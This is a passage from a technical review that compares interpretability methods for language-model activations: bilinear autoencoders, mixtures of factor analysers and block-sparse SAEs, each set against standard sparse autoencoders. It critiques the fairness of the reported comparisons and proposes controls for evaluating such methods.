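A composite latent for a circle of radius r centred at the origin has the value r² at every angle, so it can detect the circle but cannot locate a point on it. On its own, it leaves half of the squared Frobenius norm of xxᵀ unexplained. Adding two more latents, with values r² cos 2θ and r² sin 2θ, makes the reconstruction exact. However, the code still can't distinguish opposite points on the circle, because x and −x have the same product xxᵀ. It can distinguish them if the circle is far enough from the origin in a direction outside its plane.

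Dooms and colleagues project the original activations onto a latent's main directions to see where points lie on a curve. Bhalla and colleagues do something similar with groups of SAE latents, but have to find the groups after training. A composite latent has the advantage of providing the small subspace directly, although its own value is not a coordinate.

Dooms and colleagues also argue that squaring makes a latent much more selective. They compare how often (w · x)² and w · x exceed the same threshold for random vectors of length one. In 1,024 dimensions, the squared latent exceeds a threshold of 0.5 about 10^56 times less often. But a square above 0.5 requires a projection larger than about 0.71 in size, so the comparison uses a stricter cutoff for the squared latent. If the cutoff for both is a projection of 0.5 in size, the squared latent is active twice as often, because it also responds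 to negative projections.

### Bilinear autoencoders and sparse autoencoders

Dooms and colleagues trained autoencoders with 8,192 latents on several layers of Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small language model. Quadratic latents had the lowest reconstruction error, followed by composite, then atomic ones. In most layers and versions, the bilinear autoencoders had lower error than a TopK SAE with k = 32. Results on Gemma-3-1B and Llama-3.2-1B were similar.

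The comparison with TopK has two problems, both because it measures error on xxᵀ. The bilinear autoencoders were trained to reconstruct xxᵀ, while the SAE was trained to reconstruct x. Also, when an SAE's relative squared error on x is small, its error on xxᵀ is about twice as large. Dooms and colleagues used the exact conversion between the two errors, but this doesn't correct for the difference in training.

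The difference in how many latents can be active matters more. The SAE could use only 32 latents per input, while the bilinear autoencoders had a penalty on dense activity but no cutoff, so all 8,192 latents could be non-zero. Even if most of those values are small, together they can hold far more information about a 1,024-dimensional activation than 32 values can. The result therefore doesn't show that quadratic latents reconstruct better at equal sparsity.

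The ranking among bilinear latents is also weak evidence for curved concepts. A quadratic latent can do everything a composite one can, and a composite latent can do everything an atomic one can, so the less restricted models should usually fit better whatever the shape of the data.

The latents' dimensions provide more direct evidence. Five directions captured most composite latents well, but most unrestricted quadratic latents used nearly all the available directions. Dooms and colleagues conclude that low-dimensional structure does not emerge unless the model requires it. Composite latents could combine only about 16 base directions on average, so their low dimension partly results from the design.

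Many of the latents are still interesting. In Qwen3-0.6B, Dooms and Gauderis found the first digits of years arranged in an off-centre circle and different senses of "new" in a triangle. They inspected about 50 candidates and thought most of the concepts were linear, although roughly half showed some additional nonlinear structure. In the later study, one latent placed the "de" in names such as Catherine de' Medici between the English "of" and unrelated uses of "de". But these are selected examples, and no raters compared them blindly with SAE latents.

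Quadratic latents also did not solve feature instability. Individual latents agreed by just 15 to 50% between autoencoders that differed only in their sparsity penalty, but the autoencoders' overall maps from input to reconstruction agreed by more than 90% when the penalties were similar. Gerasimov and colleagues found a similar pattern in SAEs, whose latents varied between seeds within a more stable shared region.

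### Regions with their own coordinates

Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, divide activation space into regions and give each its own small set of coordinates, much like the combination of clustering and local PCA that Budd and colleagues analysed. Their model, a mixture of factor analysers, assumes that an activation from region k has the form

x = μₖ + Wₖz + noise,

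where μₖ is the region's centre, Wₖ has ten columns and z is a list of ten coordinates. Training adjusts the regions to make the observed activations as probable as possible. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that an activation belongs to each region.

Shafran and colleagues trained 12 of these mixtures on two layers each of Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B, using 100 million activations per mixture. Each mixture had roughly 1,000, 8,000 or 32,000 regions. Some regions were narrow, such as one for the token "National", and others covered broad themes such as film genres.

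This model assumes a union of manifolds. An activation usually belongs mainly to one region, so the model does not use one region for its topic and another for its grammar. In the example of 1,000 circles, each of 32,000 regions would have to blend many combinations of circles, and ten coordinates could not describe all the differences between those combinations.

A single concept can also span several neighbouring regions. Shafran and colleagues examined 670 regions and found that 61% shared a theme with at least one of their three nearest neighbours. For example, neighbouring regions represented happiness, surprise and other emotions. A researcher still has to group these regions to see the whole concept, though each region has local coordinates that a single SAE latent lacks.

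To compare interpretability, Shafran and colleagues split each reconstruction into parts and divided the total length of the interpretable parts by the total length of all parts. The mixtures scored 0.96 on average and the SAEs 0.29. The gap is partly due to different tests. Human annotators judged a mixture's local coordinates by whether an activation's nearest neighbours shared a concept that distant points in the same region lacked. A language model judged SAE latents by whether an existing automated description matched the context.

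The score also depends on how each method divides an activation. A mixture divides it into a centre and a local offset. If the centre has length 9 and the offset has length 1, an interpretable centre gives a score of at least 0.9, whatever the offset represents. The score also ignores everything missing from the reconstruction, so a model that only identified a text's general topic could score very highly.

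Tests that intervene on a language model provide stronger evidence. One benchmark measures whether a method can isolate a variable, such as a city's continent, and change the model's answer by altering only that variable. The table gives percentage accuracy on Gemma 2 2B. The last task involves the position of the correct option in a multiple-choice question.

| Variable | PCA | SAE | Mixture | Mixture, centres only |
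|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continent | 70.0 | 71.7 | 85.7 | 86 |
| Language | 56.0 | 58.9 | 64.0 | 64 |
| Country | 53.0 | 56.1 | 60.0 | 59 |
| Answer position | 77.9 | 64.9 | 80.2 | 39 |

For the first three variables, the region centres alone did as well as the full mixture, so the local coordinates don't explain the advantage over SAEs. Local coordinates were essential for answer position, but ordinary PCA did nearly as well on that variable, and on Llama it beat the mixture, 74.3% to 70.5%. Training data may also have contributed to the gains, because Shafran and colleagues trained the mixtures for this test on the benchmark's own training examples but took the SAE scores from the benchmark's original paper.

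In a steering test, the median score for region centres was about twice that for SAE latents on Gemma and about a third higher on Llama, except at one Llama layer. The score combined how well the output matched a concept with how fluent it was. Steering towards a centre moves an activation part of the way to a typical location, while the usual SAE method adds a direction with no fixed destination. This is good evidence that region centres are useful for steering, but again it does not test the local coordinates.

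A block-sparse SAE would be closer to an additive mixture of manifolds. It selects a few groups of atoms and lets the values within each group be positive or negative. For the 1,000 circles, it could use 1,000 groups of two atoms, one per circle, and activate ten groups at a time. It would need 2,000 atoms, compared with 4,000 in a non-negative SAE. Fel and colleagues' block-sparse designs did much better than TopK on artificial manifolds. But the researcher has to choose a group size, and groups of two would split the six-dimensional curve for character counts among at least three groups.

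### What a fair comparison requires

These designs are hard to compare fairly because they store information in different ways. A mixture with 8,000 regions and ten directions per region stores 88,000 vectors, about as many as an SAE with 44,000 latents. It encodes each activation with ten coordinates and about 13 bits to identify the region. The earlier example of an SAE with 64 active latents uses 64 values and about 664 bits to identify the active latents. Even with the same number of weights, the codes would therefore hold very different amounts of information. Researchers could round the values to a fixed precision and compare the error at several total code lengths.

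Researchers comparing these designs should also train the models on the same activations and measure error on the same target. For interpretability, raters should judge units from every design with the same procedure, without knowing which design produced them. Independent replication matters because designers usually put more effort into tuning their own models than the baselines. The results for VAEase, bilinear autoencoders and mixtures of factor analysers described here all come from the models' designers.

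Even with these controls, better reconstruction would not show that a model's assumed geometry is correct. In the earlier example of an evenly filled square, one principal component leaves half the variance unexplained, while a mixture that divides the square into ten strips, with one coordinate along each, leaves only 0.5%. The mixture reconstructs the data much better even though they are two-dimensional and contain no curves or separate pieces.

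A better encoder can create a similar advantage, as O'Neill and colleagues found on artificial data built entirely from fixed directions. A new architecture might therefore outperform an SAE on language model activations only because it identifies the same kind of directions more reliably.

Researchers could separate these explanations by testing on synthetic vectors built from an SAE's own atoms. They would preserve how often the atoms occur and how large their values are, but draw the atoms independently so that groups of them no longer trace curves. If a new model has the same advantage on these vectors as on real activations, curvature is unlikely to be the cause. If curvature matters, the advantage should be larger on real activations, especially for concepts such as character counts, where the evidence for a continuous curve is strongest.
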